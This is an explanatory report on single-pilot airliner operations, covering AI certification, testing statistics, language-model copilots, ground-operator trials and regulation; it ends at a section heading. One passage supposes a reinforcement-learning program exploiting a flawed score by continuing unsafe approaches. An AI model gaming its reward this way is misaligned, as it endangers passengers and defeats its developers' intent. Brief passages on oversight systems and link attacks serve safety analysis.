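#### Train, then freeze

During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to reduce its errors on the examples. EASA wants records of how the errors changed, and evidence that repeating the process gives similar results. Daedalean retrained its network on different parts of the data to check that it did not depend heavily on a few pictures. EASA does not currently accept functions that continue learning in service, because the function in use would no longer be the one that passed the tests.

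#### Test on the unfamiliar

The central question is generalisation, or how well the network performs on examples it was not trained on. *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Certification Challenges in Future Single Pilot Operations (SiPO)* (Ziakkas, Suckow and Pechlivanis, 2023) calls it the biggest problem. The paper also reports that people resisted AI certification less once the researchers presented it as a W-shaped process, but this is not evidence that the process works.

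Mathematicians can sometimes put an upper limit on the gap between a model's error in training and its error in operation. EASA gives this classic formula:

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, d measures how complicated the patterns this type of model can fit are, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If d is one million and the developers have a million training pictures, the limit is 0.83. A network that made no errors in training could then be wrong up to 83% of the time in service. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take more than 120 billion pictures. Real networks usually do far better, but developers cannot use the formula to prove it. EASA accepts that such limits are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large independent test set instead.

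Developers also test stability, by making small changes such as adding camera noise, and robustness, by using fog, snow and pictures from outside the declared limits. They also search for small changes that fool the network. Formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, can show that no small change to one particular picture will move the detected corners too far. So far these proofs seem to cover only small changes to individual pictures, not every picture the camera might take.

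Engineers can also map which parts of an image most affected the network's output. If the network relies on a hangar beside the runway, it may fail at an airport without one. These maps help engineers find such faults, but a reasonable-looking map does not prove that the network will work correctly on other images.

#### Check it again on the aircraft

The network that passes these tests usually runs on powerful computers on the ground. To install it in an aircraft, engineers convert it to another format and may round its settings to save memory. They must then repeat the tests on the installed version, with the real camera and the rest of the system connected.

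Choosing a computer to run the neural network is a separate problem. Developers commonly use graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, but EASA says these chips need new guidance, partly because their timing can be hard to predict. Daedalean's test flights used uncertified commercial hardware, so they provided evidence about the network but not about a finished product.

Finally, developers check whether the tests covered every requirement and whether the declared limits still make sense. Monitoring continues in service because new runway lights or an ageing camera can gradually make real conditions differ from the training data. Recorded differences between the camera-based position estimate and other navigation sources would reveal this.

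### The arithmetic of testing

A manufacturer might hope to skip all this and simply fly the system until nobody could doubt it. If failures occur at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is about e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, the manufacturer needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = 3/r

For a rate of one in a billion per hour, T is three billion hours without a failure. A single failure during the trial would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion. Less severe failure conditions need much less testing:

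| Failure condition | Failure-free hours needed | Ten test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year | 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| Major | 300,000 | 30 years | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 30 million | 3,000 years | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 3 billion | 300,000 years | 1,000 years |

The last column assumes that airlines let the function run in the background on ordinary flights without affecting them. Such a trial could support a claim about a major failure condition within weeks, if somebody could tell when the function was wrong. This is fairly easy for a runway recogniser, because other instruments also measure the aircraft's position. It would be much harder for a function that recommends diversion airports, since there may be no agreed right answer.

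If 10,000 computers each simulated flight at 100 times normal speed, they would complete three billion hours in about four months. Those hours would show how the function behaves in the simulated world, which may contain mistakes. If the simulation's designers had never thought of a particular kind of glare on a wet runway, the function could pass every simulated hour and fail the first time that glare occurred in a real flight.

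Counting pictures instead of flights is also misleading. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 1,800 in a three-minute approach. Low sun that hides one runway corner may hide it in hundreds of consecutive pictures, so a million pictures may amount to only a few hundred independent tests. And after every significant change to the network, the earlier hours may no longer count.

Engineers could not test conventional software for three billion hours either, so regulators instead accept evidence about how it was developed. Learning assurance is meant to justify similar trust in machine-learning functions, but the industry does not yet have decades of service showing that functions developed this way rarely fail.

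### Giving the learned part a smaller job

Designers avoid needing the three billion hours mainly by arranging the system so that one wrong output from the learned part cannot cause an accident. The runway recogniser could be used in three quite different ways.

In the first case, the camera alone guides every landing, with nothing to check it. An undetected error could destroy the aircraft, so the full one-in-a-billion target applies, and no practical test can show that the system meets it.

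In the second case, the aircraft uses the camera only after the pilot has collapsed. If each step of the recovery is allowed to fail once in 5,000 incapacitations, about 15,000 realistic landings without a failure would be enough. That is a large but feasible programme. The landings would have to include bad weather and night. The camera would also have to stay disconnected from the controls on all other flights, or its errors would matter on those flights too.

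In the third, the camera checks another navigation source. If the main system gives a dangerously wrong position once in 100,000 landings, and the camera misses one such error in 100, a dangerous error goes undetected once in ten million landings, even though the camera is only moderately reliable. This works only if neither fog nor a wrong airport map affects both systems. The camera would also raise false alarms. At one per 1,000 landings, an airline with 1,000 landings a day would average one unnecessary aborted approach a day.

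The required rigour of development depends on the worst effect of an error as well as its frequency, so the numbers alone do not determine it. EASA initially excludes machine learning from levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, it initially accepts only the lowest level that carries any requirements. It also bars developers from lowering the level of individual items inside the learned component.

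Even Daedalean's modest system could exceed these limits, because in EASA's example its errors could contribute to a hazardous failure condition, which would normally call for Level B. A manufacturer would have to reduce the harm the system could do, for example by adding an independent conventional check. Landing an airliner without a conscious pilot is far more critical, so under the present limits the learned part could assist a conventional landing system but not replace it.

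### A standard that is still a draft

EASA's objectives specify what a manufacturer must demonstrate, but often not how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from DLR, points out that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them. An American report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), finds uncertainty about how to certify machine-learning functions with confidence.

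The industry's main attempt to fill the gap is a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International formed a committee for it in 2019, with members from companies, regulators and universities. They opened a draft for public comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Committee slides from that month list June 2026 as the target publication date (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

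The committee missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, along with a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. So a manufacturer designing a virtual copilot now has to agree many of its methods with the regulator case by case. Publication will help, but a standard for developing learned functions will not by itself prove that any particular function is reliable enough.

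### What Proposed Issue 3 adds

EASA's Proposed Issue 3, the June 2026 draft of the *Concept Paper*, extends this approach beyond learning from fixed sets of examples. EASA calls it the last issue planned under its current AI roadmap. It is non-binding guidance in preparation for rules.

In reinforcement learning, a program might learn to fly an approach by trying millions of times in a simulator and receiving a higher score for smoother, safer landings. There are no labelled pictures to inspect, so developers have to justify the range of scenarios, the realism of the simulator and the score itself. If the score rewards a precise touchdown but doesn't penalise a late decision to abort, the program may learn to continue approaches that a good pilot would abandon.

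Symbolic AI starts from explicit knowledge. A diversion planner might store the facts that an A350 needs a certain length of runway, that rain increases that length, and that one airport is closed. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the blog post about the draft's opening chapters, explains that EASA does not treat this as ordinary software because the program combines the facts into conclusions that nobody wrote down. Engineers can read each fact, which is an advantage over a neural network. But they still have to show that the collection is correct and complete, because a missing fact can be as dangerous as an image missing from a neural network's training data.

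For Level 3 functions, the draft allows an independent "operational oversight system" to replace remote human oversight. If the only pilot is incapacitated and the radio link to the ground has failed, nothing else is left to oversee the virtual copilot. The system would have to recognise a bad decision by the virtual copilot without sharing the data or assumptions that led to it, a difficulty common to all machine cross-checks.

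The draft also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI function clearly makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce its required assurance level by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failure conditions. That makes sense for a warning system added to today's two-pilot aircraft. A lone pilot with a virtual copilot, however, should be compared with two pilots. The virtual copilot would make a lone pilot much safer, but a manufacturer that claims credit for that improvement is ignoring the safety lost by removing the second pilot.

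### Large language models

Large language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing, are the most capable candidates for the conversational parts of a virtual copilot. They are also the hardest to fit into learning assurance, because a pilot can ask them anything, in any words, while a runway recogniser has one task and a list of declared conditions.

Most manufacturers would buy such a model instead of training one. EASA's Issue 2 allows for ready-made models in general and lets developers rely partly on the supplier's documentation. Developers must still build their own test set, show that the model suits the new task, and deactivate the functions they don't need. Deactivating functions is easy in a program with separate modules, but a language model uses the same parameters to write checklists and poems, so developers can't switch off one without affecting the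 other. Suppliers also seldom disclose enough about their training data for anyone to judge whether it is complete or be sure that it didn't include the test questions.

#### Good on average, less good every time

An average score can hide a weakness that matters in a cockpit, where a pilot needs the right answer every time. A language model that is right 97% of the time on a single try will get five answers in a row right only about 86% of the time, if its errors are random.

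Real errors need not be random, though. In the *AeroCopilotBench* trials of simulated emergencies, the best model passed 72.6% of its runs and passed all three attempts on 53% of the tasks. If its failures had been random, it would have passed all three on only about 38%, so some emergencies must have been reliably easy for it and others reliably hard. The hard ones are more worrying because asking the model again does not help.

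Tests of a cockpit function should repeat each question and vary its wording. A pilot who asks "Can we make Faro?" or "Is Faro within range?" should get the same correct answer every time, and a test that asks each question only once would miss much of the inconsistency. Developers can make a model always choose its most likely answer, which removes most of the variation between answers to identical questions. This doesn't correct an answer that is wrong every time, and it does little to prevent different answers when the wording changes.

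Even 97% accuracy is far below what a critical function needs. If a function gave one answer an hour, was wrong 3% of the time, and nothing caught its errors, its failure rate would be 3,000 times the limit for a major failure condition.

#### Can anyone certify one?

One view is that nobody can certify a language model for a critical task. Developers cannot list every input it might receive, explain why it gives a particular answer, or test it for long enough to find its rarest errors. Better benchmark scores do not solve any of these problems. EASA's scope seems to reflect some of this caution. It covers AI built for specific jobs, and *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* quotes the draft's statement that general intelligence "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified".

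The other view is that regulators certify a specific function in an aircraft rather than everything a model can do, and that a designer can make that function small. Suppose a language model listens to air traffic control but may output only a heading, an altitude or a frequency. Conventional software rejects any frequency that the local airport does not use and any altitude below the terrain. The pilot, who heard the same message, confirms the rest. To show an error rate below one in 10,000 messages, developers would need the model to process about 30,000 varied recordings without an error, an ordinary amount of work. A wrong but plausible heading could still get past the software, so the pilot's check matters.

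Regulators are moving cautiously towards this second view. Proposed Issue 3 brings language models into scope but strictly limits how critical their tasks may be. The formal rule proposal of November 2025 is narrower and leaves generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Airlines are starting with uses on the ground, where there is time to check an answer. At an EASA event, for instance, Lufthansa Group presented a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model.

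Language models could also be used during development, rather than on the aircraft, to write conventional avionics code, draft its tests or search the requirements for contradictions. Engineers would then check the results to the usual standard. EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026 that a tool may not need its own approval if people fully and independently verify its output. A model's inconsistency does the least harm in this role, because a wrong line of code would have to go undetected through months of checking before it could reach an aircraft.

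On the present evidence both views are right, and they are largely compatible because the first concerns critical tasks and the second concerns tasks that a designer has made less critical. But many of the bounded uses rely on a pilot's confirmation to be safe, which is a problem for single-pilot flying because an incapacitated pilot cannot confirm anything. A language model can suggest a diversion airport to a healthy pilot, who then decides whether to use it. If the pilot collapses, the suggestion would become the decision, so the aircraft should take that decision from a simpler system that engineers can check in full.

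## How does single-pilot flying relate to unmanned aircraft?

If an airliner's only pilot is incapacitated, the airliner becomes an unmanned aircraft with passengers aboard. Either its automation lands it, or someone on the ground flies it remotely, much like a large drone. Single-pilot airliners and unmanned aircraft therefore need much of the same technology. Unmanned aircraft use it on every flight, while an airliner would need it about once in a million hours, but with far more lives at stake.

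| | Single-pilot airliner, healthy pilot | The same airliner after the pilot collapses | Remotely piloted cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in command | The pilot aboard | A ground operator, if the data link works | A remote pilot |
| What the automation must do alone | Routine flying, with a pilot ready to step in | Everything up to the landing, if the link fails | Everything up to the landing, if the link fails |
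| Dependence on the link | Low | High, unless the aircraft can land without it | High on every flight |
| Who could die in a crash | Everyone aboard and people on the ground | Everyone aboard and people on the ground | People on the ground or in other aircraft |

The law assumes that a human is always in command. *Toward single pilot operations*, by Martins, Lieb and colleagues, gives this as the main reason an automated system cannot formally take charge of a flight. But if the pilot has collapsed and the link is down, nobody is in command in practice.

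A pilot on board also makes it easier to avoid other aircraft. Matessa, Strybel and colleagues expect a single-pilot freighter to need less "detect and avoid" equipment than a drone (*Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, written for NASA's research programme around 2015). But that advantage disappears if the pilot collapses, so the freighter can carry less of this equipment only if controllers and the automatic response to collision warnings are enough to keep it clear of other aircraft for the rest of the flight.

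### What a ground operator could do

In the simplest arrangement, every flight has its own ground operator, who does the second pilot's work. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck consider this unrealistic. It seems to have no benefit over two pilots in a cockpit, and it complicates communication between the pilot and the operator.

Most proposals therefore share operators between flights. Airlines already employ dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground, with around 20 aircraft each. Matessa and colleagues describe two ways to build on this:

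- **Hybrid:** Every dispatcher is also a trained pilot. When a flight gets into trouble, its dispatcher passes the other flights to colleagues and acts as the captain's copilot.
- **Specialist:** Ordinary dispatchers follow the flights, and hand a troubled one to a ground pilot who is on standby.

A hybrid operator needs training for two jobs, while a specialist needs only a pilot's training. However, the specialist starts with no knowledge of the flight, and the hybrid operator already has some.

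A harbor pilot helps with departures and arrivals in one busy area, such as the airspace around New York. The name comes from the local pilots who guide ships into port. About 100 nautical miles before the descent begins, the harbor pilot studies the aircraft's displays and contacts the captain, who explains the plan for the arrival. The harbor pilot normally becomes the pilot monitoring, handling the radio and entering route changes, while the captain controls the flight path. At the gate, the captain releases the harbor pilot to help another flight.

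A ground operator provides a human cross-check during departure and arrival, when the workload is highest and there is the least time to react if the captain collapses. How much the operator should do is still an open question. Martins, Lieb and Friedrich ask in *The Ground Station Operator in Single Pilot Operations* whether the role should be active or passive during these phases. An operator who only watches requires less coordination from the captain, but is more likely to lose concentration.

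*The Training of Operators in SPO* (Schmid and Stanton, 2019) reports that systems analyses ruled out a single pilot with no ground support because it was less resilient. This is a good argument for providing ground support, but it doesn't show that the aircraft can rely on getting a response.

### NASA's trials with ground support

*Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, summarises a series of NASA experiments that tested these ideas. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew difficult diversions, sometimes side by side and sometimes in separate places. When they were apart, the pilots were less sure who was flying and whether the other had entered a setting. In a shared cockpit, one pilot can see the other's hand on the altitude knob.

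In the second experiment, with 18 crews, the researchers added shared charts, video and a display showing who was responsible for each task. Crews with this display talked more and shared more of the information they needed for decisions. But when a captain asked for help, the ground operator stopped rerouting other flights around storms, which was their second job. The researchers concluded that an operator helping one troubled flight should not be looking after any others.

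The third experiment, reported in *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2015), tested whether an operator can join a flight without having followed it beforehand. Thirty-five airline pilots acted as ground operators for flights over the Rocky Mountains that had to divert because of bad weather and problems such as a failed hydraulic pump. In a third of the scenarios, the operator had never seen the flight before the captain called. In another third, the operator had been following it as one of ten aircraft. In the rest, the operator had also dealt with an earlier request from its captain.

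This head start made almost no measurable difference to the operators' ratings of safety, workload during the diversion or their own effectiveness. Operators with no head start took 5.0 seconds on average to answer questions about the situation, while those who had followed the flight without speaking to its captain took 6.7 seconds. One possible reason is that some pilots found it hard to keep the problems of different aircraft apart.

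These results suggest that specialists could work, at least in the cruise. But the captain was always healthy and could explain the problem. If the captain collapsed, the operator would have to work out the problem from the displays. Brandt and colleagues warn that the operator might take too long to catch up during an aborted take-off or landing, and suggest harbor pilots for those phases.

Later trials gave operators a whole fleet to monitor. Five dispatchers and five pilots each worked through two one-hour scenarios with about six diversions per scenario. They said automatic alerts made monitoring easier. However, one participant was not always sure what the software was prioritising when it recommended an airport, and relied more on personal judgement. The pilots were more wary of interruptions from the ground than the dispatchers were.

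### SAFELAND: turning the airliner into a remotely piloted aircraft

SAFELAND, an EU-funded project that ended in 2022, worked out what people on the ground should do when a single pilot collapses. Martins and colleagues set out eight steps for a collapse in the cruise:

1. A health monitor detects the collapse, and the automation disables the cockpit controls so that the pilot cannot move them by accident.
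2. The autopilot follows the last clearance and alerts the cruise operator, who is supporting several flights and tries to reach the pilot by voice.
3. Once the cruise operator has confirmed the collapse, they take command, transmit the emergency code and ask controllers to clear the surrounding airspace.
4. A stand-by operator studies the flight and then takes command, so that the cruise operator can return to the other flights.
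5. The automation gives the stand-by operator a list of suitable airports, based on factors such as runway length and weather.
6. The stand-by operator chooses one, with help from controllers and the airline.
7. The stand-by operator agrees a route with controllers and sends it to the aircraft.
8. The aircraft lands itself.

During departure and arrival, each flight has its own ground operator, who keeps it until landing, so there is no handover to a stand-by operator.

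The ground operator sends headings, altitudes, speeds and routes, but never flies the aircraft with a stick and throttle. SAFELAND therefore cannot replace automatic landing. The operator contributes judgement, mainly about where to land, and gives controllers someone to talk to.

The first two steps leave a gap in command. The aircraft has disabled the pilot's controls, but nobody on the ground has yet confirmed that the pilot has collapsed. A healthy pilot is meant to be able to take the controls back after a false alarm. A confused pilot might also take them back, but SAFELAND does not address that problem because it covers only total incapacitation.

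Command also brings legal liability, so a ground operator who takes over could be liable for an accident. Martins and colleagues warn that handing a flight from one operator to another increases liability risks. As automation takes over more tasks, liability would shift towards the companies that make it.

In *Evaluation of operating procedures for single pilot incapacitation*, Martins, Lieb and colleagues tested the procedure with five airline pilots as ground operators and five air traffic controllers. Each pair handled one pilot incapacitation on the way into Düsseldorf and another in the cruise over Hungary. The controllers found it much like the emergencies they already handle. The pilots liked the procedures but were less happy with the ground operator's job. Four missed having manual control, and three wanted a second ground operator to share the decisions.

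The pilots also wanted to see and hear more. A ground operator cannot smell smoke or feel vibration, and cannot tell from an alert that the pilot is incapacitated what has happened. Several pilots suggested a cockpit camera, a shared audio channel and a way to talk to the cabin crew.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* concludes that the concept "could be a robust proposal". The simulation only partly supports this, because it showed that the procedures made sense to the people using them but did not test them in bad weather, alongside other failures or with an unreliable data link. According to CORDIS, a follow-up project, RESPONSE, is adding digital assistants and a system to detect incapacitation.

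### How many operators would a fleet need?

Suppose that an airline has 100 single-pilot flights in the air. Each needs a dedicated operator once in 100 flight hours, and each call lasts an hour. On average, one flight is receiving help at any moment. If the calls are independent, the chance that exactly k flights need help at once is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m, the average number of calls in progress, is 1. With one operator on duty, a captain who calls has about a 63% chance of finding the operator busy. With three operators, the chance that all are busy is 8%, and with six it is about 0.06%. So six people could replace 100 first officers and immediately answer more than 999 of every 1,000 calls.

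But calls for help often share a cause. If a storm closes a large airport, 20 captains might call within a few minutes, and 14 would have to wait. A healthy captain can usually manage alone for a while, but an aircraft with an incapacitated pilot needs help immediately, so the operators would need to be able to stop helping a less urgent flight.

Giving every departure and arrival its own operator, as SAFELAND does, takes many more people. Suppose that these two phases together last an hour, that a cruise operator looks after five flights, as in the simulation, and that six operators stand by for emergencies. For 100 flights in progress, the airline would need roughly this many people on duty:

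| | Two-hour flights | Ten-hour flights |
|---|---|---|
| Departure and arrival operators | 50 | 10 |
| Cruise operators | 10 | 18 |
| Stand-by operators | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 66 | 34 |

These are averages, and a morning rush of departures would need more. The saving is smallest on short flights, where Harris expects SiPO to begin. On two-hour flights, SAFELAND's staffing would remove only a third of the jobs, and the airline would also have to pay for ground stations and data links.

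### Delay, lost links and attacks

A signal sent through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes almost half a second to make the round trip. Processing adds more, and Martins and colleagues cite a total of about 1.7 seconds. An airliner approaching at 140 knots travels about 120 metres in that time, so hand-flying a landing from the ground would be dangerous. The delay matters much less for choosing an airport or a heading. Satellites in low orbits would reduce the delay, but each covers a smaller area, so signals may have to pass through several.

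Matessa and colleagues' target for single-pilot passenger operations is a communication link with a 0.3-second delay and a failure probability of one in 100 million. The links available when they wrote had a 40-second delay and a failure probability of one in 100,000.

They also describe what should happen if the pilot collapses and the link fails on the same flight. The onboard automation detects both problems and transmits the codes for radio failure and emergency. It informs the chief flight attendant, picks the nearest suitable airport, flies there and lands. The dispatcher runs the same planning software on the ground, compares its suggestion with the aircraft's new track, and tells controllers where the aircraft is probably going. Using the same software on both sides makes the aircraft predictable even without a link, which helps controllers keep other aircraft out of its way.

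The aircraft must be able to land without a link to the ground because the recovery may fail only about once in 1,000 incapacitations. If landing required a link, and the link were unavailable 1% of the time, lost links alone would cause ten times the allowed number of failures. A single event, such as an electrical fire, could also both incapacitate the pilot and cut the link. A ground operator can improve the outcome after the pilot collapses, but the aircraft must not depend on one.

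Remote control also creates a new danger, because an attacker who broke into a ground station might be able to fly several single-pilot airliners. Nobody can fly an ordinary airliner from the ground today. SAFELAND's aircraft would reject commands beyond its performance limits, but an airliner can descend into a mountain without exceeding those limits, so the aircraft would also need to check commands against the terrain. An attacker who could trigger a false incapacitation alert might also lock a healthy pilot out of the controls.

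In one of Matessa and colleagues' scenarios, the ground pilot unlocks the cockpit door so that a flight attendant can reach the captain. This would be useful if the captain had a heart attack, but an attacker with access to the link to the ground could also open the door for a hijacker. The aircraft could block all ground control until its own monitor detected that the pilot was not responding. The pilot could also have a switch to cut the link, but a pilot who intended to crash could use it to prevent the ground pilot from intervening.

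Matessa and colleagues warned that ACARS, the text-message system airliners already use, had no message security, so an attacker could trick a pilot into accepting a false clearance. A pilot may notice that a clearance is odd and query it by radio. Automation flying alone would need to verify who sent a message and recognise an unsafe instruction even when the sender is genuine.

The ground operator is another possible point of failure. Someone who has watched uneventful flights for hours may have to take over as captain of one within a minute. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say too little is known about how boredom and sudden jumps in workload affect ground operators. Matessa and colleagues suggest rotating pilots between several weeks of flying and a week on the ground, which would maintain their flying skills but not their alertness during a quiet shift.

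### What unmanned programmes can prove

The Cessna Caravan, a small single-engine turboprop used to carry cargo, already flies with one pilot, and Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, wants to fly it with none. In November 2023, the company's Caravan taxied, took off, flew a circuit and landed in about 12 minutes with nobody aboard, according to Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Marks First Caravan Flight Without Pilot*. A remote pilot supervised from 50 miles away, and observers watched from the ground.

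In October 2026 the company began demonstrating automatic taxiing, take-offs and landings at Albuquerque's main airport under a federal programme (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). A safety pilot was aboard, and another pilot supervised from more than 700 miles away (Nexithon Technologies, 2026, *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation*).

Reliable Robotics has a contract with the US Air Force, and its uncrewed system has military airworthiness approval (LaPara, 2026, *SpaceX Alum's Firm Raises More Cash to Pursue Uncrewed Flights*). Civil certification is slower. In March 2024, AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology* (2024) gave 2025 as the expected date of the first approval. By October 2026 that approval was still 18 to 24 months away, and it will require a pilot in the cockpit. The company's chief executive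 thinks flights without one are at least three years off.

Joby, which makes electric air taxis, has also converted a Caravan. *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the aircraft flew 3,199 miles with no control inputs from its safety pilot. At around 200 miles an hour, that is about 16 hours of flying. By the statistical rule of three, 16 hours without an intervention show only, with 95% confidence, that pilots would need to intervene less than about once every five hours on average.

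A working fleet would produce much better evidence. Fifty uncrewed cargo aircraft making four landings each per day would complete 3,000 landings in 15 days, about the number needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. A recovery system on an airliner would almost never be needed in service, so its manufacturer would have to arrange such landings as tests. Uncrewed fleets could also provide years of records on link outages, handovers between operators, and how many aircraft one person can supervise.

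How much of this carries over depends on what is being measured:

| Evidence from unmanned aircraft | Use in an airliner's safety case |
|---|---|
| Link delays and outages | Good, if the airliner uses the same network over the same routes |
| Operators' workload and handover errors | Fairly good, but a remote pilot expects to be in command, while an airliner's ground operator does so very rarely |
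| Automatic landings | Limited, because an airliner is heavier and faster and needs a longer runway |
| Avoiding other aircraft | Limited, if the flights take place in quiet airspace |
| Overall accident rate | Poor, because the acceptable risk is different |

The last row matters most, because an uncrewed freighter that crashes in a desert may kill nobody, and its operator could plan to put it down in an empty field if everything else failed. No airline could plan to do that with 200 passengers aboard. The quiet airspace is also part of the company's business. When the US Department of Transportation announced the federal programme, it praised the company's focus on small, rural communities. The pilots' union, ALPA, makes the same general objection in a heading of *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), "Different Environments, Different Rules".

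### Is one pilot a step towards none?

Matessa and colleagues propose a gradual path to single-pilot passenger flights. Military crews would first fly long cruises with one pilot at the controls, followed by civil long-haul crews, then single-pilot freighters and finally single-pilot passenger aircraft. Each stage would test technology for the next and give regulators and passengers time to gain confidence. The path stops at one pilot, but the same reasoning could extend it to aircraft with no pilot on board. Once thousands of aircraft can land themselves, airlines will question whether they need the remaining pilot.

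Crew reductions might stop at one pilot for a long time, because a system that lands the aircraft only when the pilot collapses can be far less reliable than one that has to land every flight. If each flight lasted an hour and pilots collapsed once in a million hours, a pilotless aircraft would need a system about a million times more reliable to reach the same accident rate.

The opposite view is that one pilot is the worst choice, because two would be safer and having none would be cheaper. The airline has to buy an aircraft that can fly itself and also pay for a pilot, ground operators and a secure data link. The pilot mostly watches, gets bored and loses practice. Matessa and colleagues partly agree. They think automation good enough to replace the first officer without much ground support might cost as much as it saved, and they favour a compromise with less automation and some shared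 operators. But this compromise saves less than it seems to, because the aircraft still has to land by itself when the link fails.

The objection is strong on cost but doesn't account for the difference in reliability. Automation may be good enough to rescue an airliner once in a million hours long before it can replace the pilot altogether. Single-pilot airliners make sense only during that interval, and nobody knows how long it will last. That uncertainty is a serious commercial risk because airliner designs last for decades. Boeing still builds versions of the 737, which it introduced in the 1960s. If pilotless flight took 50 years to become safe enough, the manufacturer would have plenty of time to recover the cost of a new cockpit designed for one person, but if it took less than ten, the cockpit could be out of date soon after it entered service.

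The interval may be shorter for freight. Removing the pilot from a cargo aircraft removes the person most likely to die in a crash, so its automation might not need to be as reliable as a passenger aircraft's. It would still have to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft.

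## What have regulators decided, and what would they have to change?

Neither the EU nor the United States allows an airline to fly a large airliner with one pilot at the controls. EASA began work on rules for eMCO but has put it on hold. It is also writing rules for AI in aviation, but those would not change the number of pilots an airliner needs.

### The approvals an airline would need

Before an airline could carry passengers with one pilot and a virtual copilot, regulators would have to approve the aircraft, the size of the crew, the pilots and the AI. Other countries would also have to allow the aircraft into their airspace.

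| What needs approval | Main rules | Position today | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's minimum crew | CS 25.1523 in the EU, 14 CFR 25.1523 in the US | The crew must be large enough for safe operation, but the rule sets no number | Not the rule, but the manufacturer would have to prove that one pilot is enough |
| The airline's crew | ORO.FC.200 in the EU, 14 CFR 121.385 in the US | At least two pilots | The rule itself |
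| The pilots | Rules on licences, training and medical fitness | Airline pilots train to work in crews of two or more | New courses and tests, and perhaps new medical standards |
| Flights abroad | ICAO's international standards | They assume today's crews | Possibly five of ICAO's annexes |
| Machine-learned functions | EASA's AI rules, still in draft | No complete set of rules | Finished rules that also cover a machine acting without a pilot |

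The certification rule does not exclude a crew of one. A manufacturer must justify the crew size by the workload, how easily each person can reach the necessary controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. A lone pilot in the left seat would therefore need to reach every essential switch, including any now in front of the first officer. A regulator could also approve one pilot for some flights and require two for others. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck say airlines should then strictly avoid any operation the approval does not explicitly cover.

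The operating rules are the firmer barrier. EASA says the EU rule requires two pilots on duty "at their station, meaning at the controls", so it rules out eMCO as well as SiPO. EASA can draft an amendment, but the European Commission has to adopt it. The American rule requires at least two pilots for both scheduled airlines and large cargo carriers.

The training rules for small single-pilot aircraft give some idea of what airline pilots might face. Pilots must prove they can handle departures, approaches, the engines and emergencies alone. They need minimum experience before flying alone on instruments or at night, and regulators may limit how many aircraft types they can fly alone. Airline pilots would also have to practise handling failures of the virtual copilot. The EU's airline transport pilot licence requires 500 hours of multi-pilot flying, which would be hard to get if most airliners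 had one pilot.

Countries normally accept each other's aircraft and pilots on the basis that they meet ICAO's standards. A country can depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO, but other countries may then refuse its flights. An airline could therefore have permission to fly from Paris to Nice with one pilot and still need two to fly from Paris to Tokyo.

### Europe's path towards eMCO

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and the French business jet maker Dassault applied to EASA for approval of eMCO, according to the travel news site Travel Tomorrow. At the time, eMCO flights seemed possible as early as 2027 or 2028.

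In August 2022, 44 European countries asked ICAO to prepare for the change. Their paper, the European Union's *An Approach to New Operational Concepts Involving Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, requested better methods for judging manufacturers' safety cases and a review of the standards on pilot licensing, flight operations, airworthiness, air traffic services and safety management.

The 44 countries described eMCO as an early step towards more automation, "ultimately leading to SiPO". They also listed problems that manufacturers tend to mention less. Pilots' medical standards would need review, but the data to support new ones would be hard to collect. Long periods alone might affect pilots' welfare and should influence limits on working hours. The savings might be modest, because the remaining pilot would need more skill and the airline might need more support on the ground.

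The countries cited the rules for long flights by twin-engine aircraft as a model for a gradual introduction. Regulators once kept these aircraft within an hour of an airport in case an engine failed, then extended the limit in steps as engines became more reliable. The comparison is only partly convincing, because airlines could count engine failures on ordinary flights and show that the rate was falling, but nobody routinely counts the mistakes that a second pilot catches.

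EASA originally intended rulemaking task RMT.0739 to produce rules that would allow eMCO while keeping flights at least as safe as they are with today's crews. It expected the change to need an advanced cockpit that reduced workload, helped with decisions, coped with incapacitation and guarded against security threats. It also wanted good fatigue management. The task did not cover full single-pilot flying.

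Some in the industry had proposed SiPO by 2030. In early 2023 EASA's Andrea Boiardi called that date "absolutely not realistic" because automation was not yet advanced enough to provide equivalent safety. Aviacionaldia's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023) adds that even solo flying in the cruise (eMCO) would need approval from ICAO, individual airlines and their pilots' unions. Unions have no formal role in certifying an aircraft, but an airline would struggle to introduce eMCO if its pilots refused to fly it.

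### The pause of June 2025

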